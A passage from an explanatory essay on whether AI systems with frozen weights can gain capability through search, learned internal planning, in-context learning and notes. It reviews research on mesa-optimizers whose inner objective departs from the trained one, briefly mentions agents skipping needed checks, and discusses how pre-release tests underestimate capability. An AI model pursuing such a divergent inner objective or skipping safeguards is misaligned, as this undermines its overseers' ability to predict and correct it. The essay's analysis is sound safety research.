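| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still followed the rules almost always in the unfamiliar puzzles, making only four illegal moves in 1,000. All four moved a pinned piece, which has to stay put because it shields the king. The share of puzzles it solved from start to finish fell only from 58.8% to 54.7%.

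The quality of its other moves fell much further. Agreement with Stockfish measures quality imperfectly because a position can have several good moves. That explains much of the low agreement in starting positions, where 89% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. The measure may also exaggerate the failure on the boards full of knights, where White is so far ahead that many moves probably win. But in the positions with extra pieces, only 43% of the network's choices were in the top ten, compared with 94% in familiar positions.

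Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. A Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further on puzzles alone made the largest puzzle gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play.

The results were clearer in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960, which uses the normal rules but shuffles the starting position. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network came last in Horde, although it won 107 of its 500 games.

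Standard Stockfish could not play Horde because its search aims at checkmate and White has no king. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a variant that supports Horde's rules. The network has no explicit objective, and it could play passably because some of its tendencies, such as capturing pieces, are also useful in Horde.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared AlphaZero-style networks for Connect Four with a program that solves the game exactly. The networks' value estimates were best for the most common positions and tended to get worse for rarer ones, even though the rarer positions took less computation to solve because fewer continuations remained. Search therefore takes little computation in the positions where these networks are least accurate, which helps explain why networks and search work so well together.

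### Playing better than everyone in the data

A network's training data can also be a poor guide to how well the network can play. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players rated below a cutoff. With cutoffs of 1000 and 1300, the networks reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data.

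The mechanism is the same as in the earlier quiz example. Weak players blunder in different ways, so in many positions the most common move is better than the typical one. The effect depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the system favours its most probable output. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network that reproduces the players' mixture of moves exactly can't beat the best of them. The network can beat the best player when the temperature is close to zero. Anyone running the model can usually change the temperature without changing the weights.

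The network with a cutoff of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied data, since stronger players agree more often and leave fewer individual errors to cancel out. They also stress that the effect comes from removing errors and is not evidence that the network finds solutions a human expert couldn't.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on what simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts wrote mainly about their own specialities, a model could answer almost perfectly even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

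Questions that required combining facts from two specialities were harder, because no single expert could answer them. The model scored 34% on these questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it scored over 60%.

These results count against any attempt to infer a model's limits from the abilities of the people it learned from. They are weaker evidence that a model's abilities grow after release because, apart from changes to the temperature or to how the model writes its answer, the extra skill is already there when training ends, and a good test would find it.

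### Why exact rules favour search

The games support part of the argument. Networks without search were weaker than the same networks with it, and their play deteriorated as positions became less familiar. But in every game where researchers have made the comparison, search made the network stronger without changing its weights, so fixed weights do not imply fixed capability. A developer who tested AlphaZero's policy alone would have underestimated the complete program by almost 700 rating points.

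However, board games are close to ideal for search. The program knows exactly which moves are legal and what position each one leads to, so it can explore a thousand continuations without accumulating prediction errors. Every finished game also has a definite result, which replaces the network's guess when the search gets that far. Marino and colleagues' simulated robots had neither advantage, and extra optimization at test time generally didn't help them.

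Even in chess, a search that can't reach the end of the game depends on its scores for unfinished positions. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between chess engines in which Leela, losing, built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break down. Without search, their network assigned a 76% probability to a draw and 93% to the only move that held the draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the game as virtually won. Its score stayed that way for over 100 moves before the game ended in a draw.

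## Can a frozen network carry out a search inside itself?

In the chess and Go programs, the search was ordinary software built around a network. The safety argument also assumes that the network does not search internally. If training can produce a network that does, knowing that a policy is amortized is of very little help in predicting how it responds to cases outside its training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The training process is also an optimizer, called the base optimizer, which searches through possible weights for ones that score high on the base objective. The objective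 that the trained network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective.

By this definition, a system isn't an optimizer just because it gets good results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that plans routes to red things will competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues worried that such a network might also take extreme actions its programmers never intended, because its search could find them.

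### The objection from fixed depth

Millidge doubted this because a forward pass has a fixed length and no loop. A 15-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) does 15 rounds of computation on every input, however much searching the problem needs.

A reader of his post replied that nobody knows which architectures a direct optimizer requires. The idea that it needs loops comes from textbook search algorithms, and networks without loops can represent a very wide range of functions. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into its calculation of how good each action is. A network can therefore contain a search if somebody builds one in. It is harder to establish whether training produces a search that nobody designed, and how large such a search can be.

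### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory gives a partial answer to the second question. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) summarizes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers directly, without writing out intermediate steps, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple gates can compute these functions in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, although the layers may get wider as the input grows. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about such transformers put them inside this class.

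An example is a game with five cups, one of which hides a ball. The input is a list of swaps, such as "cup 2 with cup 5", and the task is to find where the ball ends up. Following the ball takes one step per swap. A parallel method can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps, and each doubling of the list adds another round. If widely believed conjectures are true, no method with a fixed number of rounds works for lists of every length.

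The game becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do up to a million layers of computation in sequence, but only the written tokens carry information from the top of the network back to the bottom.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much this adds depends on the number of written steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result as saying that a polynomial number of steps (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length) gives exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues reach a somewhat larger class, P/poly, which allows a different circuit for each input length.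 With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

### What the theorems leave open

These limits apply to inputs that grow without bound. The merging method handles over a million swaps in 20 rounds, so a network of moderate depth could in principle play the cup game on any list of swaps people are likely to give it. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the theorems don't rule out a fairly deep search inside a large enough chess network.

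The theorems also restrict long chains of dependent steps much more than wide comparisons. Scoring 1,000 candidate plans in parallel and picking the best takes few sequential steps, as long as each plan is easy to score. Millidge's objection is therefore strongest against a search that runs many steps within a single pass, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. The proofs typically construct a transformer that imitates a simple computer and uses the written tokens to record its state and memory. Training on text and rewards may never produce such weights. A model that could in principle run any algorithm may still lose track of the ball after 30 swaps, so finding out what a trained network does requires looking inside it.

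### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network without its search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, with a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one did not, because they expected these to require more than simple rules of thumb.

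The main technique is activation patching. The network first runs on a slightly altered board, such as one with a pawn removed. It then runs on the original position, but with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered run. If this makes the network much less likely to choose the right move, the replaced activations must have held information the decision depended on.

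The informative square was the destination of the player's second move, which Jenner and colleagues call the third move because they count the opponent's reply as the second. Patching this square in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

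The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of roughly 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a very simple model that predicts a fact from another network's activations. It identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

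This is strong evidence of look-ahead in puzzles selected to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which a search would have to do. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal continuations. Disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if the consequences of both lines affect its choice. Cruz also used a probe to find traces of the seventh move, though it was much less accurate that far ahead. He could not determine whether the network was planning or had learned sophisticated patterns.

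### Weighing moves in parallel

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated every layer of a newer Leela network with simpler parts called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average, and by under 2% when the network gave one move a much higher probability. The network seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate features. A fixed number of layers permits this kind of wide, shallow comparison.

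In the position the researchers studied most closely, White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers altered the activations as if a black rook were defending the square, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, so the network uses information about the defence. But removing a white pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability to 91.7%. Even a one-move search would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

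*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports the same weakness on a larger scale. It identifies 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranks first in some middle layer of Leela's network but not in the final layer. Look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, and almost half end in checkmate, but the late layers favour safer moves over sacrifices. In 97% of them, the network's value estimate is higher after the right move than after the one it chooses, so a program that compared the two resulting positions would have corrected the mistake. Adjusting the activations to counteract this preference for safety recovered 71.7% of the solutions without changing any weights. A test of the network's chosen moves would have counted these puzzles as failures, even though the network had computed the right answers.

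### Plans in a box-pushing network

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by rewards alone. They gave them no model of the game's rules and no search program, but they did give them a loop:

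$$h_{k+1} = g_\theta(h_k, x)$$

Here x is the network's input, h is its internal state, and the weights θ are the same on every pass. The best-known version has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries h over to the next move. Such a network doesn't have the fixed depth that Millidge had in mind.

A loop also lets researchers give the network more computation without retraining it. Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, seeing the same board while their actions had no effect. On levels of medium difficulty, the networks then solved about 5% more. A simpler looped network did not improve, so a loop alone does not guarantee that extra computation will help.

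In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million weights, and got a similar gain of 4.7% from six waiting steps. Without the extra steps, the network tended to push the first box onto its target too early, which could block the rest. It had also learned to gain extra computation by walking in circles at the start of some levels, even though every step reduced its reward. Its internal plan improved faster during these walks than at comparable moments, and forcing it to wait six steps before moving removed about three quarters of the early circles.

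Probes can read the plan directly. In the 2024 experiments, they predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also changed the plan, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added activation patterns meaning "never go here" along the short route and a pattern pointing down the long one. Adding these patterns in the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When the agent had to choose which way to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

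### Does the Sokoban network search?

A network can have a plan without having searched for it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and drop routes that proved blocked. They thought this strongly resembled a parallel two-way search.

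Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, mostly resolved the disagreement by working out what many of the weights do. One group of activations means "a box on this square will go right", and there is a similar group for each of the other directions. Some weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one.

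The network meets most of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, though its objective is not very explicit. Training penalized every step slightly, but the path activations don't record that penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited rate, so a short one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make it take a longer route. The network's internal process therefore selects for something different from what training rewarded, though the difference is harmless.

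### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence from language models is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method much like the one Lin and colleagues later used for chess. The prompt gave the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote any of the second line. The model then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

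The researchers altered these features to test whether they mattered. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The model had therefore chosen an ending before writing the line and picked the earlier words to fit it, although its training rewarded predicting one token at a time.

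Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their analysis of the Sokoban weights applies to every input. The rhyme also needs a much smaller plan, with a few candidate words and one line to write.

### How far is this from open-ended search?

A chess engine can search deeper with more time, and a general planner can take a new goal and look for any sequence of actions that achieves it. The trained networks here do something narrower. Leela's network looks a few moves ahead, mostly along lines that already seem promising, and can miss a checkmate in one. The Sokoban network makes long plans, but only for pushing boxes onto targets, and its way of extending paths is specific to a grid.

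More computation doesn't let the Sokoban network search without limit either. Its success rate begins to fall slightly after about 16 waiting steps. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so that it could handle larger boards. The modified network solved levels three to four times the size of those in training, but it failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 squares across, however long it waited. In the original experiments, a related network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours.

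Researchers have shown short look-ahead inside a single pass and real planning inside a small looped network. None of these experiments found an open-ended search for an arbitrary goal inside one forward pass, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on the safety argument. But the argument's unstated premise, that an amortized policy does no search of its own, is false for at least one trained network. A developer can't establish the premise for another network just by describing how it was built, because the network trained by Guez and colleagues learned to search without being programmed to.

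### Language models with a loop

Developers can also remove the depth limit from language models without using written steps. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion weights whose middle section can run repeatedly before each token is produced, as in the Sokoban equation. The developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so a user can choose the number afterwards. Scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions, up to about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights uses.

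Escaping the fixed-depth limit can take few repetitions. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve tracking problems like the cup game and tell whether two points in a network of links are connected. Adding one repetition each time the input doubles in length provides that growth.

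A looped model weakens the safety argument in two ways. Its success on a task can depend on the number of repetitions, which a user can change after release, so a test at 8 repetitions may underestimate what the same weights can do at 64. Its intermediate results are also activations rather than text, so anyone checking how it reached an answer must rely on probes and patching like those used on Leela and the Sokoban network.

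## Can a model learn new skills while its weights stay frozen?

A looped model gets more out of the same weights by running them more often. An ordinary language model can also do new things because of the text in its context. Suppose a prompt contains "blick 3 = 7", "blick 5 = 11" and "blick 10 = 21", followed by "blick 4 =". A good language model will continue with 9, although "blick" is a made-up word that nobody trained it to use. With other examples in the prompt, the same weights would follow a different rule.

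Researchers explain this kind of in-context learning in two ways. On the retrieval account, "double it and add one" appeared many times in the training data, and the examples only help the model identify which familiar rule applies. On the learning account, the model runs a learning procedure in its activations and fits a rule to the examples, much as a training program would.

The safety argument is stronger if models only retrieve skills they learned in training, because training then fixes the list of tasks they can do, and developers could in principle review it. If models can run a general learning procedure, the list also depends on whoever writes the context.

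### A learning step inside a layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. The context contains N pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), which all follow one hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict the output for a new input x. Gradient descent starts from a rule that always answers zero and adjusts it to reduce the squared error on the examples. After one step, its prediction for x is

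$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different places in its context. In the simplified version, an attention layer compares the current input with each earlier item, multiplies each result by a value taken from that item, and adds up the products. If the layer compares x with each xᵢ and uses a scaled yᵢ as the value, it computes exactly the formula above.

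Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the hidden rule is "multiply by 3", and the new input is 3. The correct answer is 9. With a learning rate of 0.2, one layer predicts 4.5, a second reduces the remaining error to reach 6.75, and a third reaches 7.88. The error halves at each step, as in the earlier squaring example, but here the network measures the error on the examples in its context, and its weights don't change.

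Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such networks on random linear rules, without specifying a method for solving the problem. The trained networks had either the weights of this construction or weights that behaved almost identically, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Networks with several layers matched gradient descent run for as many steps as they had layers, and some did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers called the trained networks mesa-optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

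This is strong evidence that frozen weights can contain a learning procedure, but only in small networks solving simple problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected this procedure to explain a limited part of what full transformers do. Mittal and colleagues consider it unclear how far such findings extend beyond these special set-ups.

### Solving tasks that were not in the training data

Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) by varying the number of tasks in a network's training data. The tasks were again linear rules, each defined by eight numbers. The researchers drew a fixed set of M rules at random and trained a transformer on an unlimited supply of fresh examples of those rules, with some noise in the outputs. Then they tested it on new rules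 from the same distribution, giving it up to 16 examples of each.

Mathematics supplies the best possible predictor for each situation. A predictor that knows the M training rules, and nothing else, should weight each rule by how well it fits the examples so far and then average them:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

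Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training rule and σ² is the amount of noise. This formula describes ideal retrieval. If any rule could come up, the best method is ridge regression, which fits a rule directly to the examples while shrinking its coefficients slightly towards zero.

With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the ideal retriever, performing as well as possible on rules from its training and poorly on new ones. With more rules, its predictions shifted from retrieval towards ridge regression. By 32,768 rules, it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, while the ideal retriever did much worse.

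Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more examples of each rule while keeping the set of rules fixed. When the set was small, this made the network specialize in those rules. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, further training on the same rules made the network better at rules it had never seen. The threshold was lower for a smaller network and rose only about in proportion to the size of the rules, from roughly 16,000 rules when each consisted of eight numbers to 65,000 when each consisted of 32.

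Memory limits alone don't seem to explain this. Raventós and colleagues also compared the network with a retriever that stores each rule only approximately, with the imprecision tuned to work best on new tasks, and the network still did better.

These results bear on the claim that an amortized system only models its data. Millidge expected that such a system would learn a perfect statistical model of its dataset as compute grew. In this experiment, the perfect model is the ideal retriever, which by definition has the lowest achievable error on the training rules. Above the threshold, the network had a slightly higher training error than the retriever but could solve tasks that the retriever could not.

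Someone could fairly reply that the network was modelling the wider population the rules came from. But that makes the claim much less useful to a developer, because almost none of the tasks in that population are in the training data.

However, the new tasks were still very similar to the old ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes tasks that fall between those seen in training from tasks outside that range. Raventós and colleagues drew their new rules from the same distribution as the training rules, and their experiment gives no evidence that a network trained on linear rules could learn chess from its context. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

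Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports memorizing and generalizing predictors in three settings, including guessing the contents of an urn and classifying items. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors for random sequences. A predictor that estimates the pattern from the sequence itself overtakes a simple memorizing predictor as the data become more varied, but it needs around 10,000 items to approach the best possible performance.

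*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives Millidge's limiting case some theoretical support. In its model of text, the amount of data needed to learn the general in-context method does not depend on the number of topics, but the amount needed to specialize grows with it. When the topics are varied enough, the model therefore learns the general method first, and specialization later replaces it. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, even after training small networks four times longer. In the theory, more variety also makes the general phase last longer, and few datasets are as varied as the text used to train language models.

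### Learning by trial and error

In the experiments so far, the context contained worked examples, but an agent often has to find out for itself what works. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues tried to train a network that could do this once its weights were frozen. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the complete history of each run, including the early attempts, when it performed badly, and the later ones, when it had become skilled. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of history covering several attempts. Accurate predictions have to reflect the improvement in the actions from one attempt to the next.

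In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a grid of 81 squares. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. The frozen transformer improved across attempts and ended near the best possible score on mostly unseen combinations. It needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from, although that algorithm finished slightly higher. A transformer trained only on expert play generally failed to improve. For the method to work well, the context had to cover two to four attempts.

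*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a blog post, questions whether the transformer learned a learning algorithm. It suggests that the network may copy its previous attempt whenever that attempt went well. In a small dark room, a network that wandered until it received a reward and then returned to the same square would produce an impressive learning curve.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar criticism of the whole line of research. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game and then beat it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat the boss, not how to learn. Byrnes proposes ending the recorded histories while the original algorithm is still improving, then checking whether the frozen network surpasses the best play in those histories. He knows of no convincing demonstration of this.

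His criticism is a good reason to doubt that these networks can learn indefinitely, but it matters less for testing before release. If an agent fails on its first attempt and succeeds on its fifth with the same weights, a test that stops after one attempt will underestimate its ability, whichever explanation is correct.

Language-model agents tend to do better when their context contains earlier attempts with scores attached. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores are responsible. The researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or left them out, and the agents improved almost as much as with the true scores. They also tested six models on coding problems with a fixed set of earlier attempts. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over starting fresh, 133 improved but did at least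 as well with random or reversed scores, and only 14 did best with the true ones.

Shuffled or corrupted attempts worked about as well as real ones, provided they were relevant to the task. Showing a model its earlier programs mainly made it repeat them. The share of new programs that matched an earlier one rose from 16% to 34%, and the increase included poor programs as well as good ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that what a model already knew limits this kind of improvement, which supports the retrieval account.

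Developers can train a model to learn better from its own attempts. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained language models on five games, including Minesweeper, Hangman and Wordle. A model had three attempts at each puzzle and earned a reward for every success, so using an early attempt to gather information could increase its total reward. They then froze the weights and tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, and larger models gained more from the training.

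Mastermind is quite similar to Wordle, since both involve guessing a hidden sequence from structured feedback. Still, the training strengthened a way of learning that carried over to games the developers had left out. If developers test the model only on the games in the training set, they won't find out how well it learns other games.

### A measured gain from context alone

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning in context with learning in the weights under the same conditions. A model with 9 billion weights worked on 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one software project, writing programs that handled files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one financial database. Within each setting, the tasks came in random order. The researchers scored the model's first attempts at each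 task before it could learn anything from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

Without memory, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. When its context included records of its earlier attempts and their results, it succeeded 49.4% of the time. Updating the weights as well raised this only to 51.6%. The agent received no demonstrations and no help from a stronger model.

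Contrary to the safety argument, this is capability growth without a change in weights, since the agent's score on tasks it had not yet tried rose from about 29% to 49%. Much of what it learned was probably information about its surroundings, such as how a database is organized, because the records of its work show that it spent fewer steps looking things up. It also became careless, often skipping checks it needed for the current task. Training the weights helped restore those checks.

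Kwon and colleagues' results are consistent with this one, because their agents repeated a single problem, while Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent could carry facts about a setting from one task to the next. Larger models can also show gains of this size. *TextualRL* (2026) describes a method that compares groups of attempts, proposes changes to an agent's written instructions, and keeps a new version only if it scores well on separate tasks. The method raised GPT-5.5's scores by an average of 24.4 percentage points across six benchmarks without changing its weights.

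### Notes and memory files

A context eventually fills up or ends, so an agent that learns over weeks needs to store what it has learned elsewhere. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, argues that written notes can achieve most of what people expect from continual learning, which means updating a model's weights during use. At the end of a job, the model writes short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up later.

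The post gives an example with invented but plausible numbers. A model has a context of one million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. The post acknowledges that current models aren't very good at writing or using such notes, because this requires judging what information a fresh copy of the model would lack. It also predicts that gains in general intelligence will come only from new models.

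*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that rewrite a model's prompt with methods that update its weights, using a sequence of unrelated subjects. One prompt-rewriting method raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method was applied to biology. Some weight-updating methods kept more of what they had learned. But a written playbook did accumulate useful experience when the agent stayed within one kind of task.

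Researchers disagree about how much context can achieve alone. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that it typically can't match the gains from updating weights, and that combining the two works best. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context contributed far more than weight updates, but their streams had only 21 to 44 tasks each, which may be too few for much useful training.

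Papers also disagree about what counts as a change in the system. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that the function from context to output stays fixed, and that improvements held only in the context disappear when the text containing them drops out. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats the software and text around a model as places where capability can accumulate. Both descriptions are accurate, but testing the model without its notes measures only the fixed function. Notes have one safety advantage over weight updates, because people can read and delete them.

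### Byrnes's case that frozen weights are not enough

Byrnes argued in 2026 that all these methods fall far short of "real" continual learning, by which he means a process that lets a learner build entirely new ways of understanding the world, each on top of the last, and discover things nobody has shown it. His examples include AlphaZero improving over a million games and a person changing over 20 years in a new career. He doesn't think any set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without those years of learning.

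Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games by adjusting its weights in response to the score. Suppose somebody trains a transformer to predict the network's moves as it goes from random play to skilled play over a million steps, then freezes the transformer and lets it play. The deep Q network might continue to improve over the next ten million moves and discover strategies the transformer never saw, but Byrnes says the frozen transformer would not.

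An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could identify the learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer has to reproduce the effects of millions of weight updates using only its activations. Byrnes accepts that von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer can imitate a few such updates, but he thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to make them.

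In a second thought experiment, a language model trains on data that contain no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything derived from it, then receives several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in them connects unfamiliar concepts to each other, so a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is cannot understand a sentence about row operations.

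A person in this position would study for weeks or months, until changes in her brain made those sentences easy to read. The language model's weights never change, so Byrnes says it has to make sense of the book again every time it writes a token. He expects it would fail in the same way even if the context also contained the notebooks of the mathematicians who invented the subject.

The technical core of his argument is serial depth, the number of dependent steps that fit into one forward pass. To understand eigenvectors, a model must understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If each idea takes five layers to work out from the one before it, a 100-layer network reaches the 20th idea at its top layer and has no layers left to use it. One reader made the same point in terms of gradient descent, arguing that a transformer can run only about as many steps of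 it in one pass as it has layers, however long its context is.

### Can notes or stored activations make up for it?

Byrnes's main opponent in the discussion replied that the limit applies only to a single pass. As in the cup game, a model can write down its conclusions and build on them in later passes. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several versions, and to detect when one isn't working.

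Byrnes answers that the notes a model writes for itself are just more textbook material. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that was never trained on linear algebra, the model can't write such a textbook for itself. He grants that a language model could emulate any computer program by writing out every step, but he doubts that anyone would get real understanding this way.

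The central disagreement is about how many layers a model needs to read an explanation of a new idea. A good note saves layers when it replaces a long derivation with a short result in terms the model already understands. The more the result depends on other new terms, the fewer layers the note saves. Nobody has measured how quickly the savings shrink for large models, so Byrnes's argument makes a limit plausible but doesn't establish where it is.

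His opponent also pointed to the activations that a transformer stores for earlier tokens. Later passes use them, so for the next token, adding to this store is not very different from updating weights. This is a good answer to the claim that the model reads its context afresh each time, because it does not have to process the textbook again for every token. But another reader pointed out that the stored activations from the bottom layers contain very little processed information, and only the higher layers can use those from further up. The store therefore saves repeated work but does not add serial depth.

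The most important reply for safety is that dangerous or transformative work may not require the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. His opponent agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but argued that automating AI research might need few new concepts, because machine learning, statistics and computer science already have well-developed ones and many easy improvements remain to be found.

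Byrnes's own position allows for much of this. He says that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer system could be similar. An attacker needs facts about that system, which fit easily into a model's context, and skills that programmers and security researchers have already written about at length.

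### What AI's mathematical results can decide

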